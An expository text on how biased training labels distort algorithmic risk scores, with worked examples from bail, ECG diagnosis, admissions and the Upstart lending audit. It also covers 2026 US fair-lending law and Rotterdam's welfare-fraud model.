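An arrest label has other faults besides missing some crimes. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, set out these faults in a causal diagram, where an arrow means that one thing influences another. Let *X* be the recorded features, *Z* what the decision-maker knows but the database does not contain, *D* the decision, *Y* the ideal target and *Y′* the label. In a bail case, the main links are:

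- *X* → *D* and *Z* → *D*: the judge reads the file and also hears the defendant speak. If the court uses a score, the score affects the decision too, but only through *X*.
- *D* → *Y* and *D* → *Y′*: a person in jail cannot burgle a house, and police cannot arrest them for it.
- *Y* → *Y′*: an offence sometimes leads to an arrest.

*X* and *Z* are also connected to *Y* and *Y′*, but the direction of causation varies. For example, an undetected disease may have caused the symptoms in a patient's file, whereas losing a job may lead someone to commit a crime.

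Each source of bias involves a different part of the diagram and gives an auditor something different to ask.

| Source of bias | What happens in a bail score | What the auditor asks |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The label records arrests, not offences | Who can offend without an arrest, or be arrested without offending, and does this vary by group or place? |
| Intervention effects | Supervision after release prevents some crimes, so a risky person looks safe | What would have happened under a different decision? |
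| Selective labels | The outcome is missing for everyone the judge detained | Whose outcomes are unknown? |
| Selection bias | Judges detained some kinds of defendant more often, so the data contain few of their outcomes | What determined who was released, and which groups does that leave out? |
| Confounding | Something the judge knew, but nobody recorded, affected both the decision and the outcome | What did decision-makers know that the database does not show? |

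Measurement error can affect any label. The other four problems arise only when the decision can change the outcome. A model that estimates the nutrients in a meal cannot change them, so it has none of these four.

Selective labels and selection bias usually occur together, but selective labels can occur without selection bias. If a judge released defendants by lottery, the outcomes of those kept in jail would still be missing, but the released defendants would be representative of all defendants.

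Guerdan and colleagues also separate two steps that developers tend to merge. In the first, *measurement*, the developer decides how to estimate the ideal target from the records. In the second, *prediction*, a model learns to predict that estimate. Someone who trains a model on rearrest has assumed in the first step that rearrest equals reoffending. Testing the model on held-out records checks only the second step. Guerdan and colleagues classified published methods for combining human and machine judgement, and five of them relied on the same kind of assumption, that the label equals the ideal target.

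They suggest comparing several proxies, as Obermeyer and colleagues' playbook also advises, and repeating an analysis under different assumptions about the error, as in the COMPAS example. Another suggestion is the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues in which the auditor imagines a model that predicts the label perfectly and asks what concerns remain. In Tennessee, such a model would rate someone who was going to commit a simple assault in Memphis at about half the risk of someone who was going to commit one in Nashville.

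### Outcomes that only some people have

Suppose 200 defendants have identical files. Half have family in court who will house them and get them to work. The judge sees this, but the database doesn't record it. To isolate the effect of selective labels, suppose also that every new crime leads to an arrest.

| | Family in court | No family in court |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Released by the judge | 90 | 10 |
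| Of these, arrested again | 9 (10%) | 5 (50%) |
| Would be arrested again if the judge released everyone | 10 | 50 |

The training data contain only the 100 people the judge released, 14 of whom police arrested again. A model trained on them gives all 200 defendants a risk of 14%, although the true average is 30%. If the county then releases everyone with a score below 20%, it releases all 200, and 60 commit new crimes instead of 14. A test on held-out records would not have revealed the error, because those records come from the same skewed sample.

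Some databases record missing outcomes as negative, which hides the fact that they are missing. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studies this problem in medicine, where developers often count a patient without a test result as healthy. If 20% of both men and women have a disease, and doctors test 80% of the men but only 40% of the women, chosen at random, the records will show the disease in 16% of men and 8% of women. A model trained on these records will estimate women's risk at half of men's, and doctors who follow it will test even fewer women.

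Chang and Wiens propose a correction that trains a model on the tested patients, uses it to estimate the probability of disease for the untested ones, and retrains on everyone. It then repeats the estimation and retraining, taking into account how likely each patient was to be tested. This reduced the bias in simulations and in a task based on real hospital records, without making the predictions worse overall. But the method assumes that the recorded features are sufficient to predict the disease, and it cannot learn about kinds of patients whom doctors never test.

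### When the ranking turns upside down

If the features are not sufficient, training on tested patients can be worse than useless. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studies models that use an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to detect a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Some forms of this condition leave clear marks on an ECG, but others, such as unstable angina, may leave none. Doctors can confirm the diagnosis only with an invasive test, which they give to few patients.

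Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients with a normal ECG have a form of the disease that the ECG doesn't show. Doctors notice chest pain or abnormal blood results in most of these 50 and test 40 of them. They also test 38 of the 950 healthy patients. Among patients with a normal ECG, 40 of the 78 tested (51%) are ill, compared with 10 of the 922 untested (1%). Of another 1,000 patients, all with an abnormal ECG, 350 are ill. Doctors test 90% of these 1,000 whatever their other symptoms, so 35% of both the tested and the untested are ill. A model trained on the tested patients learns that a normal ECG signals a higher risk than an abnormal one, although among untested patients the risk is far higher with an abnormal ECG.

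Schubert and colleagues found this kind of reversal in patients from an American emergency department. They trained three models to predict who would need a procedure to restore blood flow, using data from patients who had the invasive test. The models had AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77 among tested patients. Among untested patients, they ranked the risk of a serious cardiac event within 30 days worse than chance, with AUCs of 0.38 to 0.48.

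They then trained models on specific diagnoses, using data from a Chinese hospital, and applied them to the American patients. Models for three types of heart attack still had an AUC of 0.68 to 0.71 among untested patients. The model for unstable angina had an AUC of 0.31. In the tenth of untested patients it ranked as lowest risk, 34.3% had a serious event, compared with 5.7% in the tenth it ranked as highest risk.

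Such events are only a rough sign of a missed diagnosis, since they can have other causes. But the pattern also held for deaths, and it matches the researchers' simulations, where the reversal occurred only when testing was selective and the disease was only partly detectable from the model's inputs. Weighting the tested patients to resemble the untested ones prevented the reversal when the weights used both the ECG and what the doctors knew, but not when they used the ECG alone. Developers normally don't have the doctors' information.

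The diabetes programme in Obermeyer and colleagues' playbook relied on the assumption that untested patients resemble tested patients with similar records. The ECG study shows that this assumption can fail badly. Schubert and colleagues recommend choosing a target that the inputs can reveal and checking the model on people outside the tested group. A similar failure could occur with bail. If judges release defendants with long records only when they have a strong, unrecorded reason to trust them, a long record will look safe in the data.

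### When an extra feature makes the ranking worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that giving a model every available feature can backfire when the label is biased. Developers often do this because they expect the model to ignore useless features.

Let *Y* be the true outcome, *Y′* the label, *Z* the feature in question and *X* all the other features. *Ŷ* is the best possible prediction of *Y′* from *X* and *Z*. If error means the average squared distance between the prediction and *Y*, their theorem is equivalent to:

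error with *Z* − error without *Z* = E[Var(*Ŷ* | *X*)] − 2E[Cov(*Ŷ*, *Y* | *X*)]

The first term measures how much *Z* changes the predictions for people who are otherwise alike, and it is never negative. The second term reduces the error when *Z* moves those predictions in the right direction. If *Z* moves them in the wrong direction, there is no reduction and the error increases.

When *Ŷ* changes linearly with *Z*, the formula implies that adding *Z* helps only if, among people with the same *X*, the true outcome changes with *Z* in the same direction as the prediction and more than half as steeply. The developer should therefore leave *Z* out if, among those people, it is uncorrelated with the true outcome or if its correlations with the label and the true outcome have opposite signs.

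Where someone lives can meet this condition. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study of Seattle, where police concentrated in certain areas and, as a result, arrested Black people who delivered drugs at a higher rate than white people who did. If two people have the same number of past arrests but police patrol only one person's neighbourhood heavily, that person probably committed fewer crimes, because each crime was more likely to lead to an arrest. They are therefore less likely to offend again, but may still be more likely to be arrested again.

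In an invented example, two neighbourhoods each have 800 people who committed two offences last year and 800 who committed one. Where people live does not affect their behaviour. Next year, 80% of the two-offence group and 20% of the one-offence group will commit one offence. The table covers the people with exactly one arrest last year.

| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an offence leads to an arrest | 75% | 25% |
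| People with exactly one past arrest | 900 | 500 |
| Of these, committed two offences | 300 | 300 |
| Of these, committed one offence | 600 | 200 |
| Will offend next year | 360 (40%) | 280 (56%) |
| Will be arrested next year | 270 (30%) | 70 (14%) |

A model that uses only the number of past arrests gives all 1,400 people the same risk of arrest, 24%. Adding the neighbourhood makes its predictions of arrest more accurate, at 30% for one group and 14% for the other, but gives the higher score to the group that is less likely to offend. If a court can supervise 500 people and chooses those with the highest scores, it will reach 200 future offenders. With the simpler model, everyone has the same score, so the court would choose 500 people at random and reach about 229 future offenders on average.

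It is harder to establish whether this happens in real neighbourhoods. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used records of 25,918 felony arrests in one large American county, but had to simulate who would really offend. Leaving neighbourhood out of the risk score improved its ranking of people when they assumed that people from heavily policed areas offend less than others of the same age with the same number of past arrests, but made it worse when they assumed that such people offend sufficiently more. The county's data cannot show which assumption is right.

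They had better evidence for the health-cost score, because the data released with that study include patients' later illnesses. They trained two models to predict costs, one with 150 features and one with the 128 left after removing past costs and demographic details. For any number of places in the programme, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic conditions, and more Black patients. This fits Mhasawade and colleagues' finding that adding race to a cost model widened the gap in health.

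The theorem also helps explain why removing features achieved so little in Gillis's lending simulation. Her simulated lender recorded defaults correctly, and extra information generally improves predictions when the label is correct. The same is true if the label's errors are random and unrelated to any of the features.

### Restricting free text to a rubric

The theorem doesn't identify which features to remove, and free text contains too many to test one by one. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) instead keep only features that experts consider relevant.

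The researchers used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, including essays, transcripts, CVs and letters of recommendation. Admissions officers had given each applicant between 4 and 20 points. The researchers treated these scores as the true outcome and created a biased label by raising men's scores and lowering women's, by up to 2.5 points on average.

Models usually receive free text as an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that another program calculates from the text. Nobody chooses what the numbers represent. Isley and colleagues predicted applicants' gender from embeddings of their applications with an AUC of 0.996. Removing names, pronouns and other obvious clues lowered this only to 0.812. When they trained a model on the embeddings and the most biased labels, almost no women were among the 20% of applicants it ranked highest.

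For the alternative, they worked with admissions staff to write a rubric of 396 measures, such as the grade in microeconomics, the clarity of an essay and the strength of a recommendation. A language model then scored every application on each measure. A model trained on these scores predicted the biased label less accurately than one trained on embeddings, but predicted the officers' original points more accurately. It also selected more women and better applicants. Adding the embeddings back to the rubric made the results worse, which is consistent with the kitchen-sink theorem.

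The test favours the rubric somewhat, because the officers who awarded the "true" points judge applicants on much the same criteria. The researchers also added a simple bias that depended only on gender, and real prejudice could be subtler. For example, if past officers undervalued voluntary work because women do it more often, a model trained on those officers' decisions will give it too little weight, even if the rubric includes it. Isley and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

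A rubric would probably help less with bail decisions, because experts would surely include past arrests in it, and these have the same flaw as the label. Fogliato and colleagues point out that a criminal record is an incomplete and uneven account of what someone has done.

### The case for using arrests anyway

Defenders of arrest labels can say that nothing better exists. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues think it may be impossible to estimate the true risk of offending directly, partly because many crimes never reach the police. Victim surveys count some of those crimes but cannot follow an offender over time. Researchers have asked people about their own offences, but mostly young people in a few places, such as Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona. Conviction records omit every crime that arrest records omit, and also depend on decisions by prosecutors and courts.

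The other main defence is that judges without a score read the same criminal records, so they too may mistake heavy policing for frequent offending. Abolishing the score would leave this bias in place and could reduce accuracy, since some studies have found that statistical tools predict risk better than people do. A fair comparison would test the score and the unaided judge against the same measure of offending, but courts don't have one.

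Both points justify using arrests with care, but neither justifies treating them as offences. A judge who knows that police patrol one district heavily can discount an arrest there, though they may not. A score trained on arrests across a state will make the same error in every courtroom that uses it. Developers can reduce the error by predicting a narrower outcome, such as violence between partners, as some tools do. They can also publish how the score's accuracy and fairness would change under different assumptions about who escapes arrest.

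## Upstart's lending model and the audit of its features

Upstart is an American company that assesses personal loan applicants for banks, using more than 1,500 variables, some of them about education. The dispute over its model began with the inputs because a lender can see whether a borrower repaid, whereas a court rarely knows whether a released defendant committed another crime. In December 2020, Upstart agreed to let an outside law firm test the model for discrimination and publish the findings, except for trade secrets.

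### From test scores to an outside monitor

In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published quotes from Upstart's website for a $30,000 loan to refinance student debt. The applicant was always a 24-year-old New Yorker with the same job, income and savings, and only the university changed. Over the life of the loan, a graduate of Howard University, which is historically Black, would have paid $3,499 more than a graduate of New York University.

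Upstart's reply appears in Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021). The company said the group had used one real person's credit report over two and a half months, and that changes in the report and the model explained about half of the price differences. The group denied that the relevant changes fell within the period it had studied.

Upstart also told a group of senators that it sorted schools by their incoming students' average scores on the SAT and ACT admission tests. It placed about 2,700 schools in eight tiers, and more than 95% of historically Black colleges were in the bottom half of its ranking. Senator Warren's office published a review objecting that this method judged applicants by other students' characteristics. In July 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center (2020) and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights law organisation,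 told Upstart in a letter that its model probably broke two fair-lending laws.

Upstart dropped the test scores before any audit began. It now groups schools by their graduates' incomes. If at least 80% of a school's students belong to one racial minority, Upstart compares it only with other such schools. Suppose graduates earn $40,000 on average at such schools and $50,000 at other schools. A school in the first group whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above its group's average, so the model treats it like a school in the second group whose graduates earn $55,000.

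The agreement, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), made the law firm Relman Colfax a neutral monitor. The firm followed its initial report with a second in November 2021, a third in 2022 and a final one in 2024. It tested the model only with Upstart's changes in place and did not measure the effect of those changes, so its audit cannot show whether the test-score tiers harmed Black applicants, as the original complaint alleged.

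Most of the features the audit examined were ordinary credit data, such as balances and late payments. The education features available to the model in February 2021 included the incomes of graduates from the applicant's school, the year of the latest degree and the highest level of education reached.

### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

US lending law bans *disparate treatment*, which includes using race, or a close proxy for it, as an input. Disparate impact is a separate claim, and a court considers it in three steps:

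1. Does the model disproportionately disadvantage a protected group? The claimant has to show this.
2. Does the model serve a legitimate business need? The lender has to show this.
3. Is there a less discriminatory alternative that would still serve that need? The burden returns to the claimant.

For the first step, the monitor had to trace how the model's output leads to a loan offer. The model predicts the chance that a borrower will default and the chance of *prepayment*, which is paying the loan off early and so depriving investors of interest. A formula turns these predictions into an interest rate. If the rate exceeds every eligible bank's maximum, Upstart refuses the applicant. A gap in predicted risk can therefore lead to refusals at a bank with a low maximum and to higher interest rates at a bank with a high one.

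For approvals, Relman Colfax calculated the selection-rate ratio and treated a ratio below 0.90 as a disparity large enough to matter. It chose a stricter threshold than the 0.80 that American employment regulators traditionally use because a lender can change an automated model and predict the effect more easily than an employer can change a hiring test. For prices, the firm divided the difference between two groups' average interest rates by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely rates vary among all applicants, and set the threshold at 0.30. If two groups paid average rates of 20% and 19% and the standard deviation was 5 percentage points, the result would be 0.20, below the threshold.

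Upstart did not know its applicants' race, so the monitor estimated it from surnames and addresses, much as the researchers on tax audits did. The ratio of Black to white applicants' approval rates was below 0.90 in all three quarters examined between early 2021 and early 2022, but the public reports do not give the exact figures. Women were also approved less often than men, but their ratio stayed above 0.90. Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced somewhat higher prices, though none of these gaps reached 0.30.

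The monitor did not adjust these figures for income or credit history. Adjusting for them would assume that the lender's usual criteria have no fairer substitute, but whether they do is the question in step three. The disparity alone therefore doesn't prove that Upstart broke the law, and the monitor says it often finds disparities of this size in credit models. Upstart called the gap "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities" in a statement quoted in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

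The monitor skipped step two. It assumed that Upstart could show a legitimate need to predict default and prepayment.

### Did the features stand in for race?

Regulators and courts have not precisely defined a "close proxy". The monitor took it to mean a feature that helps the model solely or largely because it correlates with a protected attribute. It looked for such features by training simple models to predict race, sex or age from all of Upstart's features. The table gives these models' F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted members who belong to a group with the share of the group's members that the model correctly identifies. A perfect score is 1.

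| What the models predicted | Random guessing, using each group's share of borrowers | Best result from Upstart's features |
|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 |
| Being 62 or older | 0.062 | 0.557 |

The features predicted race only slightly better than guessing, and no single one stood out. The monitor condensed them into uncorrelated variables, kept some of these, and then had to discard about 200 of those before the rest predicted race no better than guessing. The information about race was spread thinly across many variables, as it was in Gillis's mortgage data.

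Several features revealed age. To test whether that was their only use, Relman Colfax retrained the model separately on borrowers under 62 and on older borrowers, with and without those features. A feature that helps only by separating older from younger borrowers should not improve accuracy within one age group. Removing the features made at least one of these models significantly less accurate, so they seem to carry other information as well. Relman Colfax still advised Upstart to make the graduation year less precise, for example by grouping together everyone who graduated before a certain year.

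This is weaker evidence about race than it looks. The monitor had only estimates of each person's race, and errors in those estimates make any feature seem less closely related to race than it is. Its tests also examined the features only as they enter the model. A machine-learning model can combine harmless-looking inputs into something that correlates with race, and the firm acknowledges that it could not see those combinations.

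### Other tests for features

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2020) proposed a test that starts from the target, in *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability Under the Civil Rights Acts*. They argue that lending decisions may differ between groups only because of differences in creditworthiness. Under their *input accountability test*, the auditor fits a line that predicts the feature from the target:

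feature = *a* + *b* × target + remainder

The remainder is the part of the feature that creditworthiness does not explain. If it correlates with a protected attribute, the feature fails.

Suppose a lender has 200 past borrowers and wants to test two features, a school tier from 1 to 8 and debt as a share of income. All the figures are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who repaid | 60 | 40 |
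| Their average school tier | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Their average debt | 20% | 20% |
| Borrowers who defaulted | 40 | 60 |
| Their average school tier | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Their average debt | 35% | 35% |

The average tier is 5.0 among all who repaid and 3.0 among all who defaulted. Subtracting these averages leaves a remainder of +1.0 for group A's repayers and +1.5 for its defaulters, or +1.2 over the whole group. For group B the remainders are −1.5 and −1.0, or −1.2 overall. School tier fails the audit because the groups, which were 2.8 tiers apart to begin with, are still 2.4 apart after allowing for repayment.

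Debt passes the audit. Group B's average debt is higher (29% versus 26%) only because more of its members defaulted. Among people with the same outcome, the two groups have the same average debt, so the remainder is zero for both. A rule banning every feature correlated with group membership would also have removed debt.

Any label bias in the target also biases the test. In a very large sample, even a trivial correlation is statistically significant, so somebody has to decide how strong a correlation must be to count as a problem.

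A feature can also pass an audit on its own and still contribute to a proxy in combination with others. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018) search for such combinations in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*. A linear model adds up its features, each multiplied by a weight. They look for any part of that sum, *P*, whose squared correlation with the protected attribute exceeds one threshold and whose influence, Var(*P*)/Var(*Ŷ*), exceeds another, where *Ŷ* is the model's full prediction. The first threshold identifies proxies for the attribute, such as race, and the second excludes those that affect the prediction too little to do much harm. The number of possible parts is infinite, but they show that an optimisation program can search them efficiently. The method applies to linear models, and Upstart's model is not linear.

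*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2020) works with any model, because it needs only the model's outputs and data on people from both groups. It matches the women as a group to the men as a group, giving each woman a realistic male counterpart while keeping the total difference in features between counterparts as small as possible. The auditor then takes the women whom the model rejects but whose counterparts it accepts, and checks which features differ most within those pairs. If the women have shorter work histories than their counterparts, the auditor has a reason to examine how the model uses work history. The difference doesn't prove that the model is biased, since work history may be relevant to the job.

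### The search for a fairer model

The monitor had found no proxies in Upstart's model, but the model still had a disparity, so Relman Colfax searched through many subsets of its features for a fairer model that could do the same job. For each subset, it adjusted the settings that control training, retrained the model and measured its error and disparities. The search was a little broader than Black and colleagues suggested when they contrasted it with their pipeline cards, because it varied the settings as well as the features.

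An auditor can plot each trained model as a point, with error on one axis and disparity on the other, and discard any model that another beats on both. The remaining models form a *frontier*, along which reducing disparity always means losing some accuracy, and the auditor has to choose one of them. The monitor ruled out any model that would create a new sizeable disparity for another group or significantly worsen an existing one.

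Upstart measures accuracy with a confidential error score that covers both default and prepayment. The monitor tested the existing model on five portions of the data and calculated the *standard error* of the average score, which indicates how far that average would typically move if the test used different data. The standard error was 10 points, so the monitor counted an alternative model as accurate enough if its average score was no more than 10 points higher than the existing model's.

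Two alternatives received most of its attention.

| Compared with the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at 0.90 or above |
| Loan offers that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Ability to identify defaulters | About the same | Misses more defaulters, but wrongly flags fewer good borrowers |

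The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2 rather than Model 4. The public report omits the existing model's error score, so readers cannot convert the 4.8 points into a percentage. The profit figures wrongly assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right. On loans from 2017 and early 2018, all three models predicted more defaults than occurred, and Model 4 overestimated them the least.

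Model 2 predicted default as well as the existing model did, so the accuracy it lost was presumably in predicting prepayment. On Bartlett and colleagues' view, a lender could not justify a racial disparity by its need to predict prepayment, because a borrower who repays early is creditworthy, only less profitable.

### How good is good enough?

Upstart had replaced its model before the monitor finished, so Model 2 was out of date. The monitor could therefore recommend only that Upstart apply the same method to future versions. Upstart accepted almost everything the monitor recommended, but not the rule for deciding whether an alternative model is accurate enough.

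Upstart compares two models on the same portions of data to see whether one is consistently better. Suppose the existing model has errors of 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520 on five portions, and an alternative has 485, 495, 505, 515 and 525. Upstart would reject the alternative because it is worse by 5 points every time. The monitor would accept it because 5 points is less than the standard error of the existing model's average, which is about 7 points. Upstart's method is the better way to tell whether a difference is real, but the monitor was asking whether a real difference is large enough to matter.

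The monitor argued that Upstart had deployed its model knowing that the error might turn out 10 points higher than measured, so the company could hardly call that level unacceptable. But accepting unavoidable uncertainty about the error is different from accepting a higher average error. The monitor's rule also gives more leeway to a lender whose tests are noisier. With 15 portions of data, as Upstart uses, the margin would shrink from 10 points to about 5. Model 2 would pass with either margin, but only narrowly with the smaller one.

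An experiment gave the monitor some support. A baseline model and a fairer alternative were trained on loans made before December 2018. On held-out loans from the same period, the alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the baseline's. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points higher, and the alternative did better on two of five portions. A model's small advantage may therefore disappear once conditions change. However, the monitor had used data up to 2021 to choose which features to drop, so the later loans were not a fully independent test.

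The law did not settle the matter. Under the official commentary on federal lending rules at the time, the test was whether an alternative could "reasonably" serve the lender's need as well. Some courts require an alternative to be "equally effective", a phrase the federal housing department rejected. The monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart.

In its final report, Relman Colfax, the monitor, warned that a lender will rarely if ever adopt a fairer model if it must be as accurate as the current one, because developers have already tuned the current model for accuracy. It said that even a thorough search for fairer models would then be "window-dressing". Upstart replied that its approach could reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this. The company also proposed a programme of cheaper loans for disadvantaged neighbourhoods, which neither the monitor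 nor the two advocacy groups would endorse. Upstart and the groups ended the monitoring in March 2024 with a joint announcement (Upstart, 2024), leaving the disagreement unresolved.

### Predicting the result of a larger search

Relman Colfax could train alternatives because Upstart supplied its data and let the firm's results be checked in Upstart's software. A rejected applicant who sues has no such access but bears the burden of proof in step three. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that such claimants could use, based on a formula for the shape of the frontier between error and disparity and how it moves as models and datasets grow. A claimant can train as few as seven small models on a sample of the data, fit the formula to the results and extend the curve to a model as large as the company's. If the company's model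 has more error than the curve predicts at the same disparity, a better one should exist.

In simulations, the formula worked even when some of its assumptions were false. It measures disparity by the difference in selection rates, so it doesn't cover every measure a court might want. The claimant still needs a sample of the data, and would be asking a judge to accept an alternative that nobody has built.

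### What searching the features can miss

Removing a feature from a model can harm the people the removal is meant to help. Many applicants have little or no credit history, and Upstart let some of them qualify through a degree or current enrolment. Without education data, the model might refuse them all for lack of evidence. Upstart's own tests, summarised by Relman Colfax, showed that its model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, and 23% to 29% more in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published these results but did not replicate them.

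That is a good argument against banning education data outright. It does not answer the question in step three, because it compares Upstart with a traditional lender and not with other models that Upstart could build from the same data. More information is not always better either, since extra features can worsen a ranking when the label is biased, as with arrest records. The monitor's search avoids both assumptions by removing each set of features and measuring the effect. But a model can approve more people from a group and still judge their individual risk less accurately. The monitor had said it would reject any alternative that judged risk less accurately for another protected group, and according to its final report, it never ran that check on Model 2.

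The monitor also searched only for alternatives to the core prediction model, leaving the pricing formula, the approval rules and Upstart's marketing as they were. If advertisements seldom reach Black borrowers with good credit, approval rates will reflect this whichever features the model uses. All the models also had selective labels, a problem that no choice of features can solve, because they learned only from loans that Upstart had approved and applicants had accepted.

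Lenders also worry that comparing models by their racial effects is itself unlawful. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded a promotion exam after seeing that white candidates did better. The Mortgage Bankers Association raised a similar objection in September 2026 when it sued to block a New Jersey rule on disparate impact, arguing that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association's lawyers called the rule "the most expansive and aggressive disparate-impact regime in the nation" (Lee (2026), in *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*).

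The risk depends on how the lender uses race. Model 2 would not take anyone's race as an input and would apply the same formula to everybody. A lender that chooses it before scoring any applicants also takes nothing away from people who have already passed. Upstart's adjustment of graduate incomes probably carries more risk, because it treats colleges differently according to the race of their students.

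### The law in late 2026

The federal government has largely withdrawn from step three in lending. On 22 April 2026, the CFPB finalised a rule, effective 21 July, stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending, does not provide for disparate-impact claims. The bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement (Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026)). It received about 64,500 comments on the rule and acknowledged that most commenters opposed it (Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026)). The regulator of national banks has also removed references to disparate impact from its guidance (Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*).

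The same rule all but stops for-profit lenders from offering special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* explains. Upstart had proposed such programmes as a way around the impasse.

The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on 29 October 2026 to overturn the rule (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). This was the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

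Disparate treatment remains unlawful, so a lender still has reason to test its features for close proxies. Upstart passed that part of the audit. The CFPB no longer supports the part that exposed a problem, which covered the low approval ratio and the search that followed. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* points out that disparate impact claims survive under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. But the Fair Housing Act covers only housing-related loans, so the state laws matter more for most personal loans.

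In September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, told businesses that they would keep enforcing those laws. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* argues that neither the president nor a federal agency can use an order or a rule to change state law or a statute passed by Congress. It describes unlawful disparate impact as harm that occurs "even when more inclusive or less harmful options are available", so the search for alternatives remains relevant in those states. The guidance creates no new obligations, and its summary does not specify how much accuracy a lender must give up for a fairer model.

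## Welfare-fraud models trained on past investigations in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Upstart could see which of its borrowers repaid, but a city has a record of welfare fraud only where an official investigated someone and decided that something was wrong. Its staff's earlier choices therefore determine both who is in the training data and how they are labeled. Rotterdam and Amsterdam each trained a model on such records. Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam ranked about 30,000 welfare recipients by risk and investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. Amsterdam spent years trying to build a fair model for screening new applications, tested it on real applicants in 2023, and then abandoned it.

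Investigations are a burden even for people who have done nothing wrong. Officials can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and Rotterdam's investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes during visits. Welfare-fraud detection was also highly sensitive politically. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, reports that Dutch authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud. Most were migrants or the children of migrants, and the national government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

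### How journalists obtained Rotterdam's model

Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that investigates public algorithms, asked governments across Europe for their code, models and training data. Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities to hand over a trained model, and getting everything took nearly two years. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that the city refused to release the training data on privacy grounds. It instead sent an HTML file with charts of each variable, but the file's code contained the real records behind the charts, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city said this "should not have happened" and asked the journalists to delete the data. They decided to keep the records until they had published their analysis with the magazine WIRED in March 2023.

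The records did not include the label, so the journalists knew who had been through an investigation but not what it had found.

### What Rotterdam counted as illegal

Rotterdam's project report, *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2018), defines the label. The team chose to predict "illegality", meaning that a person received more than they were entitled to. It decided against predicting deliberate fraud because the records often could not show intent. In practice, a past investigation counted as a "yes" if the city had reclaimed money, ended the benefit or adjusted it.

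Someone who committed fraud and someone who misread a form therefore have the same label. The rule as written also does not check whether an adjustment was downward, although the city told the journalists that its checks were also meant to find people who received too little.

The team found one serious flaw in the features. Its first data came from databases that staff had updated after the investigations. One model learned that people who lived outside Rotterdam, in Breda or Suriname for example, were much more likely to be receiving benefits illegally. The city would never have granted these people benefits if it had known where they lived. Investigators had discovered their real addresses and entered them in the databases, so the model was predicting the result of an investigation from information the investigation had produced. To fix this, the team reconstructed what the city had known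 about each person just before the investigation began.

### Whom the city had investigated

Almost all the past investigations had started with a signal, such as a tip from the public or a notice that someone had income from declared work. Others came from campaigns against particular groups. The project report lists 6,358 checks in campaigns aimed at men who lived alone or lodged with others, and 1,013 in one aimed at women who lodged with others. These checks led to a reclaimed or terminated benefit in 25% to 27% of cases, compared with 24% in a random sample of 771 recipients. The campaigns were therefore hardly better than random selection at finding errors, but they added many people from the targeted groups to the records.

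About half of the people in the training data had a "yes" label, compared with around 21% in a random sample that Braun and colleagues cite. The data included only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative dataset of that size would have had about 880. Age was nevertheless by far the most important feature in the model, and being young raised the score.

The model used 315 features. Dozens recorded appointments and other contacts with the welfare office, and about 20 concerned language. One of these stored a person's spoken language as a numerical code, and many people had the code 0, which the city could not explain. Other features recorded caseworkers' impressions, including comments on a person's appearance.

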